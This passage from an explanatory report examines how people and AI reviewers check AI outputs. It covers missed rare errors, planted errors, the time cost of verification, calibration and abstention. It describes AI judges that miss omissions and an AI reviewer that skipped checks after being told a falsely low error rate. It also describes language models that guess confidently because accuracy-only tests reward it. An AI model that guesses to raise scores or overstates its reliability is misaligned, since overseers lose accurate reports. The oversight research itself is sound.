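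If the effect carries over to AI, reviewers will notice a smaller share of errors as systems improve, but the total number they miss can still fall. At Wolfe and colleagues' miss rates, reviewers would miss 35 errors in 1,000 outputs when half are wrong (500 × 7%) and 3 when 1% are wrong (10 × 30%). The better system is still much safer, but reviewers would read 1,000 outputs to catch 7 errors instead of 465.

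The effect can also mislead a company that tests its reviewers. If half of the outputs in the test are wrong, the company will measure a detection rate of 93% and expect 0.7 unnoticed errors per 1,000 outputs at a 1% error rate, when the real number is 3. Reviewers of a system that rarely errs could also do worse than the participants in Shi and colleagues' experiment, the heart-sound trial and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study, where between a third and a half of the AI's answers were wrong.

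This extrapolates from experiments on rare targets that used visual search. Someone looking for a tumour or a gun knows roughly what it looks like, while an error in a legal memo can take almost any form. Reviewers of AI also seldom learn whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people got this feedback after every image. In some classification experiments without feedback, people did the opposite and broadened a category as it became rarer. A reviewer who did this would start rejecting outputs for trivial flaws.

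### Forming a view first

In the heart-sound trial, making reviewers commit to an answer before they saw the AI's did not help, although earlier research had found that this could reduce anchoring. In the last block, participants who judged first got 52% of their final answers right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The accuracy of the first group's unaided judgements had not fallen, so they must have changed many right answers to wrong ones after seeing the advice.

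This suggests that the first judgement is more useful if the reviewer cannot overwrite it. A hospital could store both answers, send disagreements to a second doctor, and track how often they occur. A doctor who is right 80% of the time should disagree with a system that is 96% accurate on about 22% of recordings. If the system's accuracy falls to 60%, disagreements rise to 44%, and if it is always wrong, they reach 80%. Software tracking the rate would detect that increase even if no individual doctor noticed it. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to detect a malfunction.

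A related option is to show reviewers the AI's evidence but not its conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results without its verdict.

### Planted errors

If people miss errors because errors are rare, supervisors could make them more common by planting some. Airports already do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener that the threat was fictitious.

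Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the real images contained a T. Adding 50 images with a known target, followed by feedback, helped the students find a larger share of the real targets without increasing false alarms.

In a second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was of one kind, they found more real targets of that kind but no more of the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment may explain this. People looked first at shapes that resembled the targets the researchers planted most often, and they inspected no more of the image than before.

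Supervisors can plant the right errors only if they know what kinds of error the system makes, which they don't when its errors are unpredictable. This is a serious limitation for AI oversight. Planting known types of error could even draw reviewers' attention away from new ones.

Other results on planting are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to slow down. The only one that helped was showing bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with planted cases was no more sensitive than having two people read each scan.

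Planted errors can also be used to measure a reviewer's detection rate, whether or not they improve the reviewer's performance. If a reviewer catches 12 of 30 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 40%. If the same reviewer found 12 real errors in 1,000 outputs, they probably missed about 18 more. This estimate is rough, because with only 30 planted errors the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%, which would put the total number of real errors between about 21 and 49. If the planted errors are easier to see than the real ones, the estimated detection rate will also be too high and the estimated number of missed errors too low.

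### Clearer displays

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to make errors easier to see by changing how the agent presents its work. In their second study, they compared a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Display | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Right outputs judged correctly | Average time on wrong outputs |
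|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

The checklist seems to have worked best, but each display came with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to task difficulty. Reviewers may have done worst with the flowchart because it emphasised the overall process, which usually looked sensible even when one step had gone wrong.

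The third study was a fairer test. Twelve new participants used both the agent's ordinary display and an improved checklist linked to the full record, with tasks balanced between them. Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary display and 77% with the checklist, a difference of two judgements out of 48. People who correctly identified an error took an average of 230 seconds with the checklist, compared with 271 with the ordinary display.

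The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs (54%) with each display. The small gain in accuracy with the new display came from people rejecting fewer right outputs. People who wrongly accepted an output were also more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. One possible reason is that it showed a green tick whenever the agent's record stated that it had met a requirement, even if the record was wrong. Review was faster with the new display, but the study found no sign that people caught more errors, although it was small and could have missed a moderate improvement.

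### Second reviewers

If two reviewers each notice 40% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, together they notice 64% (1 − 0.6²). In practice, some errors are harder for everyone to see. Suppose each reviewer notices 70% of one half of the errors and 10% of the other half, still 40% on average. Together, two reviewers then notice 91% of the first half and 19% of the second, or 55% overall. Evidence is mixed on whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. According to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, one study found that second readers reduced the effect and another found that they did not.

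A second AI model is a cheaper reviewer, but it has its own weaknesses. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by language models that checked whether work complied with rules. Showing the models an elaborate record of how someone had done the work led some of them to confidently reject more correct work, but it did not make the models miss more errors.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a larger gap when they tested AI judges on medical notes of the kind other AI systems might write from recorded consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error. Across eight designs, the judges scored the faulty note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time when the error was added or altered information, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%. Fox and colleagues cite a separate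 study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so human reviewers may be most useful for finding omissions.

The judges did better when they first listed the facts established in the consultation and then checked the note for each one. Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not help much. With a single prompt covering both listing and checking, the judges detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes. A slower version with separate steps detected 24.6%, with 2.7% false alarms. If 30 notes in 1,000 left something out, the single prompt would flag about 11 of them along with 60 complete notes, and miss the other 19.

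## When checking everything costs more than the AI saves

Reviewers can usually notice more errors by spending longer on each output. But if checking takes too long, it would be quicker to do the task without AI.

### The break-even condition

Let *H* be the number of minutes a task takes by hand. With AI, a person spends *P* minutes writing instructions and waiting for a draft, then *V* minutes checking it. A share *q* of drafts are wrong, and each wrong draft takes *R* minutes to put right. If the check finds every error, AI saves time only when

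*P* + *V* + *qR* < *H*

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand and the AI draft takes 5. One draft in ten is wrong and the person has to redo it by hand, so rework averages 6 minutes per task. If checking each draft takes 20 minutes, the total is 31 minutes, about half the time the task takes by hand. If checking takes 49 minutes, the total is 60 and the AI saves no time. With any longer check, using the AI is slower than doing the task by hand.

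Now suppose that all the errors lie in a fifth of the tasks, and the person can recognise those tasks beforehand. If each check takes 50 minutes, checking only those tasks takes an average of 10 minutes across all tasks, so the total falls to 21 minutes per task. The person finds the same errors as before in 40 fewer minutes per task. With 20-minute checks, knowing which tasks to check would save only 16 minutes, so it matters most when checking is slow.

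A person with this much foresight could also do the risky tasks without AI. Half of the drafts in the risky fifth are wrong, so with 50-minute checks those tasks take an average of 85 minutes each with AI (5 + 50 + 30).

| Plan | Average minutes with 20-minute checks | Average minutes with 50-minute checks |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything by hand | 60 | 60 |
| Use AI and check everything | 31 | 61 |
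| Use AI and check only the risky fifth | 15 | 21 |
| Do the risky fifth by hand and use AI unchecked for the rest | 16 | 16 |

Without foresight, someone facing 50-minute checks has two sensible options: do the task by hand or use the AI's draft unread. The unread draft takes 5 minutes but is wrong 10% of the time. If each error later costs someone *c* minutes, the average cost is 5 + 0.1*c*, which is less than 60 as long as *c* is below 550 minutes. (This ignores mistakes the person would make by hand.)

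Predicting only some of the errors still helps a lot. If the fifth of tasks judged riskiest contains only two-thirds of the errors, checking that fifth brings the average time to 19 minutes per task and lets errors through in 3.3% of tasks. Doing everything by hand would be better only if each of those errors wasted more than about 20 hours.

### How much checking is worth the time

These figures assume that checks find every error. If a reviewer notices only 40% of errors in a 20-minute check, the average time falls from 31 minutes to 27.4 because the reviewer corrects fewer drafts, but 6% of the results are still wrong.

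*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) argues that a figure for time saved means little without the number of extra errors that got through. Dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors gives a break-even time per error. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. For the brand case that Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave to consultants, the break-even time is about 48 minutes. Consultants working without AI took only 38 minutes to do the whole case, but undoing bad strategic advice would usually take much longer than 48.

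Lijo also models how long a reviewer should spend on each draft. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about *q*/κ, and each find saves *c* − *R* minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the error rate is above

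*q*† = κ / (*c* − *R*)

and the best time to spend is κ ln(*q*/*q*†).

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if it gets through, so checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each. If 1% are wrong, the reviewer should spend less than one minute. In both cases, errors get through in 0.85% of tasks, because the reviewer stops when the remaining chance of an error no longer justifies another minute. In this model, a more accurate AI system reduces checking time but not the share of tasks in which errors get through, until its own error rate falls below 0.85%.

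Making errors easier to find improves accuracy. If links to the sources halved the time needed to find an error, the share of tasks with an undetected error would fall from 0.85% to 0.42%. The exact figures depend on the shape of the detection curve and assume that the reviewer knows the error rate and how much harm a missed error would do.

A user who wants to stop checking needs evidence that the error rate is below 0.85%. By the rule of three, this takes 352 drafts in a row that someone has checked and found correct. At 20 minutes each, that is 117 hours of work. If reviewers notice only 40% of errors, the user needs about 880 clean checks instead. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.5%, which is low enough to leave unchecked, would produce 352 correct drafts in a row only 17% of the time.

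### Why small differences in skill change whether people check

The person who decides how much to check is often not the one most harmed by the errors. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who chooses what is best for themselves while an employer bears most of the harm from mistakes.

The worker chooses *d*, the probability of giving a task to AI, and *s*, the effort spent checking the result. Both range from 0 to 1. A detection function φ(*s*) gives the probability that the check finds an error, and each extra bit of effort adds less than the one before. One version is 1 − e^(−α*s*), where α measures how good the worker is at checking. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. If the worker gets a task right with probability *p*ᵥᵥ and the AI does so with probability *p*ₐ, the chance of a right result is

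(1 − *d*)*p*ᵥᵥ + *dp*ₐ + *d*(1 − *p*ₐ)φ(*s*)*p*ᵥᵥ

The worker weighs this against the effort of doing, checking and redoing the work. For any level of checking, the worker's net benefit changes at a constant rate as *d* increases. If it is worth giving the AI a few tasks, it is worth giving it all of them, so the best value of *d* is either 0 or 1. A slight change in skill can move the worker from one extreme to the other.

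The table applies the model to five workers, using Huang and colleagues' illustrative values. The AI gets 65% of tasks right, and each worker gets 75% right by hand. A right result is worth 8 units of effort to the worker, and a wrong one is worth −6. The detection function here is 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*).

| Effort to do the task by hand | Checking ability (α) | Worker's best choice | AI errors caught | Right results |
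|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.10 | By hand | – | 75% |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | AI without checking | 0% | 65% |
| 1.3 | 0.22 | By hand | – | 75% |
| 1.3 | 0.24 | AI with checking | 20% | 70% |
| 1.3 | 1.00 | AI with checking | 61% | 81% |

The first two workers are equally poor at checking, but the second finds the task slightly harder to do by hand and so gives everything to the AI and reads none of it. The fourth worker is only slightly better at checking than the third but produces worse work, because that small advantage makes delegation worthwhile for the worker while most AI errors still get through. The change from unchecked to checked delegation is more gradual. A worker for whom the task takes 1.5 units of effort starts to check once α passes about 0.16, and checks very little at first.

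These workers are neither lazy nor mistaken, but they would check more if they bore the full cost of errors, or if the employer could observe and reward checking. Workers who overestimate the AI's accuracy delegate even more and check less.

The choice is all-or-nothing partly because the worker can't predict where the AI will make errors. In the basic model, every task looks the same to the worker, who therefore has no reason to delegate some and keep others.

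Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. AI cut the average time per case by 32%, but the clinician got 15 cases fully right with it and 17 without it. The AI alone got 14 right. In the model's terms, the clinician spent most of the time checking but caught only 9% of the AI's errors. A difference of two cases could easily be chance, so this example illustrates the model but doesn't test it.

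### What over-trust costs

The time a reviewer should spend depends on the error rate, which most reviewers can only guess. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who believes the error rate is one *m*th of its true value checks too little, at a cost per task of

κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

minutes, once the harm from extra errors is included. With the values above and a true error rate of more than 8.5%, someone who thinks the AI is ten times as reliable as it is saves about 12 minutes per task on the clock but loses 33.5 minutes overall. Someone who makes the opposite mistake and thinks it is ten times less reliable loses only 7 minutes. If a reviewer has to guess, it is safer to guess too high an error rate.

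Lijo used AI reviewers to test the prediction that over-trust makes work faster and worse. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs, each containing nine figures from companies' financial filings. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up each figure in the original filing. Under its instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

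When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing. It usually checked nothing at a 2% error rate, checked every line about half the time at 5%, and always checked every line at 10% or more. It rarely made a partial check, although a single lookup caught a third of the planted errors.

In another part of the test, 12 of 40 briefs were wrong. A reviewer told the correct error rate, 30%, let none of the errors through. When told the rate was 3%, the reviewer made no lookups on 29 of the 40 briefs and let through nine of the 12 errors. This saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused an average of 135 minutes of later harm. All of the loss came from lines the reviewer didn't look up, because it corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error.

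A warning to treat the 3% figure as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

People may behave differently, since they seldom receive explicit costs and, as the heart-sound trial and other experiments found, often miss errors that are in front of them. Still, the test isolates one way a wrong belief about reliability does harm, even when the reviewer recognises every error it looks at.

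In the same experiment, checking the drafts written by the smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, was a waste. Haiku made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, and about 67 clean checks would have been enough to justify skipping review at these stakes. Having Sonnet review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, with no gain in accuracy.

### How long people spend checking

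Surveys and usage records suggest that checking takes up a substantial share of the time AI saves, but usually much less than all of it. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. Among those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking AI outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter, according to figures Codreanu gave Hall for *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

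If the seven hours saved do not already account for checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it still saves more than five. But the scientists estimated these savings themselves, and such estimates were badly wrong in METR's trial. Codreanu and colleagues also recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

Some of the work of checking comes later in the research process. In the survey, 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. AI can propose an idea in minutes, but testing it in a laboratory may take months. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that health and life scientists spent the largest share of their saved time on validation. He expects some of this validation to remain necessary as models improve, because experiments and replication are part of science. A growing backlog is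 not necessarily a loss, since scientists can choose the most promising ideas from a longer list.

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. This is consistent with scientists focusing their effort where they expect trouble. The records don't include checks made outside ChatGPT, such as reading a cited paper, so scientists may also have checked some of the other two-thirds of outputs.

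Office workers spent 37% of their AI-related time supervising and correcting output and 36% using AI to produce work, according to a survey by Glean, a company that sells workplace AI, reported by People Matters. They spent the other 27% learning about tools and building agents. The survey's headline figure of 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting" overstates checking time because it also includes giving AI tools background information.

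Low checking times can also mean that people are not checking. *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) found that 66% of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) found that checking competed with building for time in programming contests, and seemed to be among the steps participants were most likely to drop.

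The extra work then falls on someone else. In *The Workslop Crisis*, Scott cites research by Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp in which about 40% of US workers had received polished but empty AI-generated work, and each case took a colleague around two hours to fix. A survey of only the senders would have counted those two hours as time saved by AI.

Direct measurements of full checks are rare. One comes from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, which Lijo re-analysed. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a result. GPT-5, a model from 2025, produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and reviewers preferred its draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If experts redid the other drafts from scratch, the average time per task, including drafting and review, would be 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. If the rejected drafts took no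 time to fix, the average would be 113.5 minutes, about 3.6 times as fast as working by hand.

A newer model's drafts would need fewer corrections, moving the result towards the faster end of that range. But if experts still spent 109 minutes reviewing each draft, even a model that produced perfect drafts instantly could make the work at most 3.7 times as fast. To go faster, experts would have to review more quickly or stop reviewing some drafts.

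### The verification burden and evidence of net gains

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, calls the time and mental energy spent on such checks the verification burden, and argues in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) that it often offsets the gains from AI. Someone writing a report can usually tell when it is finished, but someone checking it has trouble knowing when to stop, because they don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like.

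Checking is also discouraging, because hours of careful work may find no errors. Engineers interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said they worked harder with AI because they remained accountable for output they had not written.

Feigh adds that finding an error starts another round of correction and checking. This adds little time on tasks the AI usually gets right. In the example with 20-minute checks, rechecking every corrected draft raises the average from 31 minutes to 33. But if half of the drafts were wrong, it would raise the average from 55 minutes to 65, and the AI would no longer save time. Repeated correction is therefore a good reason not to use AI on tasks it usually fails.

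The evidence does not support the stronger claim that checking cancels out AI's benefits in general. Feigh accepts that the studies do not establish a universal "tax", although Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, presented Feigh's article as evidence that errors erase any gains. Feigh cites METR's trial as a case where adding a verification step made tasks take longer. But METR randomized whether developers could use AI, not whether they checked its output, so the trial does not show how much of the slowdown came from checking.

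Several trials found net gains after participants had checked the AI's work as much as they chose to. In results that Lijo compiled, programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished a small task in 56% less time, and professionals completed writing tasks in 40% less time and earned 18% higher grades. Less skilled customer support agents resolved 30% more problems per hour and did better work. Doctors using GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case, but their reasoning scores improved. The extra time is worthwhile if a better decision is valuable enough.

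These trials are good evidence that AI can save more work than it adds on such tasks with ordinary levels of checking. They do not show that this would hold if people checked everything thoroughly, since nobody required participants to find every error. One quick read may be enough for an email, but it would be dangerous to check a drug dose that way. The tasks were also mostly short and self-contained, so participants could judge the result without much research.

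Broader data are harder to interpret. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.008) between how much time workers said AI saved them and how much more they said they produced. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* reports that in March 2026 Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between AI adoption and productivity across the economy. Time spent checking AI output may be one reason, but workers can also spend saved time on leisure or improving quality, and companies often take years to reorganise around a new technology.

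The burden of checking also depends on how many people use each output. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials, recommends that a named tutor check them before release instead of leaving each student to do it. A 50-minute check works out at half a minute per student in a class of 100, but 50 minutes per reader for a letter that one person will read. Organisations therefore have more reason to check templates and teaching materials in full than one-off documents.

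### Where checking is cheap

Automatic checks can change whether using the AI saves time. In the original example, a program that instantly found every error would cut the average time from 61 minutes to 11, and nobody would need to predict where the errors were.

Proof checkers such as Lean already do this for the steps of a formal proof. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes other systems that use the same approach without formal proofs. FunSearch, for example, had a language model propose programs for mathematical problems and kept only those that scored well when another program ran them. It was acceptable for the language model to fail most of the time, because a failed attempt used a little computing and no human attention.

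Fahn and Li point out that most office work has no equivalent, because strategy, policy advice and research summaries depend on judgement. Software is somewhere in between. Teams that use AI to write code can no longer read every line, so some write specifications and tests before the AI starts. This is worthwhile when the tests can be reused many times. Tests that take five hours to write add 3 minutes per output if they check 100 outputs, but 100 minutes per output if they check only three.

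Tests also find only the errors they cover. Suppose that in the original example they catch 80% of wrong drafts and take no human time to run. The average falls to 9.8 minutes, but 2% of the outputs are still wrong. Finding each of those errors with 50-minute checks takes a person about 42 hours, compared with about 8 hours before the tests existed. Reading the outputs becomes much harder to justify, although the remaining errors are the ones nobody thought to test for. Fahn and Li cite evidence that people also scrutinise work less when an algorithm has already checked it.

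Many people who could use tests do not. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes earlier interviews with 14 scientists who used AI to write programs. They mostly checked the code informally, by running it and looking at the result, reading it line by line, or asking the AI to explain it. Running a program quickly exposes a crash, but it can miss a wrong formula because the resulting graph may still look plausible.

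Even a perfect check may cover only part of what matters. Someone still has to read the statement that a proof checker has verified. A computer can verify the calculations behind a predicted protein function, but researchers must still make the protein and test it in a living system.

Developers of AI systems that carry out research often don't release the records that would make checking easier. Ding and colleagues examined 24 such systems and found that developers had released the code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a particular run for only 38%. Without those records, a reviewer can confirm that the program works but may have to repeat the research to find out whether a reported result is real.

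## Whether a model's own doubts can show where to look

People often don't know which of an AI system's outputs to check, but the system's confidence in each one might show them. If a language model reliably gave its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones, a supervisor could read only the low-confidence answers.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

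A model can have either quality without the other. In the table, three models each answer 1,000 questions and get 900 right.

| Confidence the model gives | Calibrated | AUROC | Errors among the 200 least confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | Yes | 0.50 | 20 (average) |
| 99% for the 900 right answers, 97% for the 100 wrong ones | No | 1.00 | 100 |
| 98% for 800 answers (784 right), 58% for 200 (116 right) | Yes | 0.86 | 84 |

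The first model is perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor with time to read 200 answers would do no better choosing them by the model's confidence than picking them at random. The second model is badly calibrated, since it is 97% confident in answers that are all wrong, yet the supervisor can use its scores to find every error.

Poor calibration is also easier to repair. A supervisor with a record of the second model's past answers can learn that those given with 97% confidence are wrong, and treat new ones accordingly. Reinterpreting the number doesn't help with the first model, because it reports the same confidence for right and wrong answers.

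### When a model should abstain

Abstention means declining to answer, or replying "I don't know", instead of giving an answer that is likely to be wrong. A rule named after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970, sets the point at which to do this. The model should abstain whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. If a wrong answer costs *w*, an abstention costs *a*, and the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the model should answer only if (1 − *p*)*w* is less than *a*, which means

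*p* > 1 − *a*/*w*

Suppose a wrong reply to a customer costs a firm $50 and passing the question to a clerk costs $5. The threshold is 1 − 5/50, or 90%. The next table compares several thresholds for a calibrated model that answers 1,000 questions. The model is 99% confident in 500 answers, 95% in 200, 80% in 200 and 55% in 100, so 100 answers are wrong.

| Lowest confidence at which it answers | Share answered | Wrong answers sent | Error rate among answers sent | Right answers withheld | Total cost |
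|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 0 | $5,000 |
| 80% | 90% | 55 | 6.1% | 55 | $3,250 |
| 95% | 70% | 15 | 2.1% | 215 | $2,250 |
| 99% | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 405 | $2,750 |

Plotting the error rate against the share of questions answered gives a risk-coverage curve. The better a model's discrimination, the faster its error rate falls as it answers fewer questions. Chow's rule gives the lowest-cost point on the curve, which here means answering only when the model is at least 95% confident. The model that is 90% confident in everything can only answer every question or none, and either choice costs $5,000.

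Chow's rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. If the model gave 95% confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time, it would send those unchecked too, and the cost would rise from $2,250 to $3,250. A supervisor who has time to read a fixed number of answers needs only discrimination. Reading the 100 least confident answers catches the same 45 errors even if the confidence values change, as long as the order of the answers doesn't.

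### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how likely it is to be right. This works with any language model, but the number is itself generated text and may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

At each step in writing, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. On a multiple-choice question, the token probability of the letter "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results in which GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its success rate after its initial training on text, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward the answers they want. Free-form answers are harder to score this way, because a model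 with high confidence in a fact can still divide its probability among many ways of phrasing it.

Researchers can also train a small program to estimate confidence from a model's internal activity. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that the internal activity of reasoning models contains information about whether a problem is solvable, even when the models go on to answer an unsolvable one. This method requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers of online services usually lack.

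Another option is to run the model again and see whether its answers agree. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this on 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. It gave the first answer if they were and abstained if they weren't. The table shows how this check changed the results. The shares of wrong and missing answers are calculated from the published scores.

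| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 45% → 37% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models, but it also removed between 7 and 13 right answers per hundred questions. It removed only a third of Claude Opus 4.5's errors. That model had abstained on a third of the questions before the check, so its remaining errors may have been mostly ones it would repeat.

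All four models date from 2025, and newer ones probably know more of the answers. The experiment still shows how much an easily obtained signal can achieve, but even with the best of these models, 13% of the remaining answers were wrong.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue in both papers that developers' own tests encourage models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025 gave no credit for abstaining.

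OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the 2025 paper, compares two of the company's models on the same kind of factual question. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that counted only right answers would rank o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. If each right answer added a point and each error subtracted one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

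Grading explains why models guess when unsure. Kalai and colleagues trace the uncertainty itself to the initial training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. Under simplified assumptions, they prove that a calibrated model fresh from this training will have an error rate on such facts at least about as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

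This gives users a rough rule for foreseeing some errors, which is to distrust details that few people would have written down. But they cannot inspect the training text, and the rule misses some errors. Kalai and colleagues note that models have often invented references to publications, even though real publications usually appear in many places.

Their remedy is to state the penalty for errors in the test question. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, Chow's rule says a model should answer only when its probability of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*), the same formula that Vafa and colleagues used. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. In the 2026 experiment, the agreement check removed many errors but lowered every model's score under ordinary grading. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check raised every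 model's score at every penalty, including zero, where the models used it to choose the better of two answers. Developers who select models by ordinary accuracy would therefore have had a reason to reject a method that made the models more reliable.

The argument shows that guessing raises test scores, but not that any particular model guesses for this reason. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the automatic scoring models trained on those ratings learn the same preference. New grading rules for public tests would not change this part of training.

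*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a more pessimistic account, based on a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must give false answers to some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless for questions outside the list. In effect, they argue that a model can always avoid errors by answering less.

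Kalai and colleagues accept that stated penalties also have a practical weakness. People rarely specify a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model could learn to abstain properly on tests and still guess in ordinary use. OpenAI's guidelines for its models at the time ranked a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but did not specify how much worse a wrong answer was. Without that information, nobody can calculate a threshold.

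Better incentives can also help only to the extent that a model can distinguish its doubtful answers from its sound ones. When the questions in the 2026 experiment included thresholds of 75% and 90%, the models abstained more often, as they should have. But without the agreement check, all four still scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

### How well models predict their own success

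A model that could predict which tasks it would fail could warn its supervisor before starting. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. The instructions warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very serious mistake. Every model overestimated how often it would succeed, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable models tended to make better predictions only among Anthropic's Claude models.

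In the second experiment, models received nine programming contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only those the model would solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

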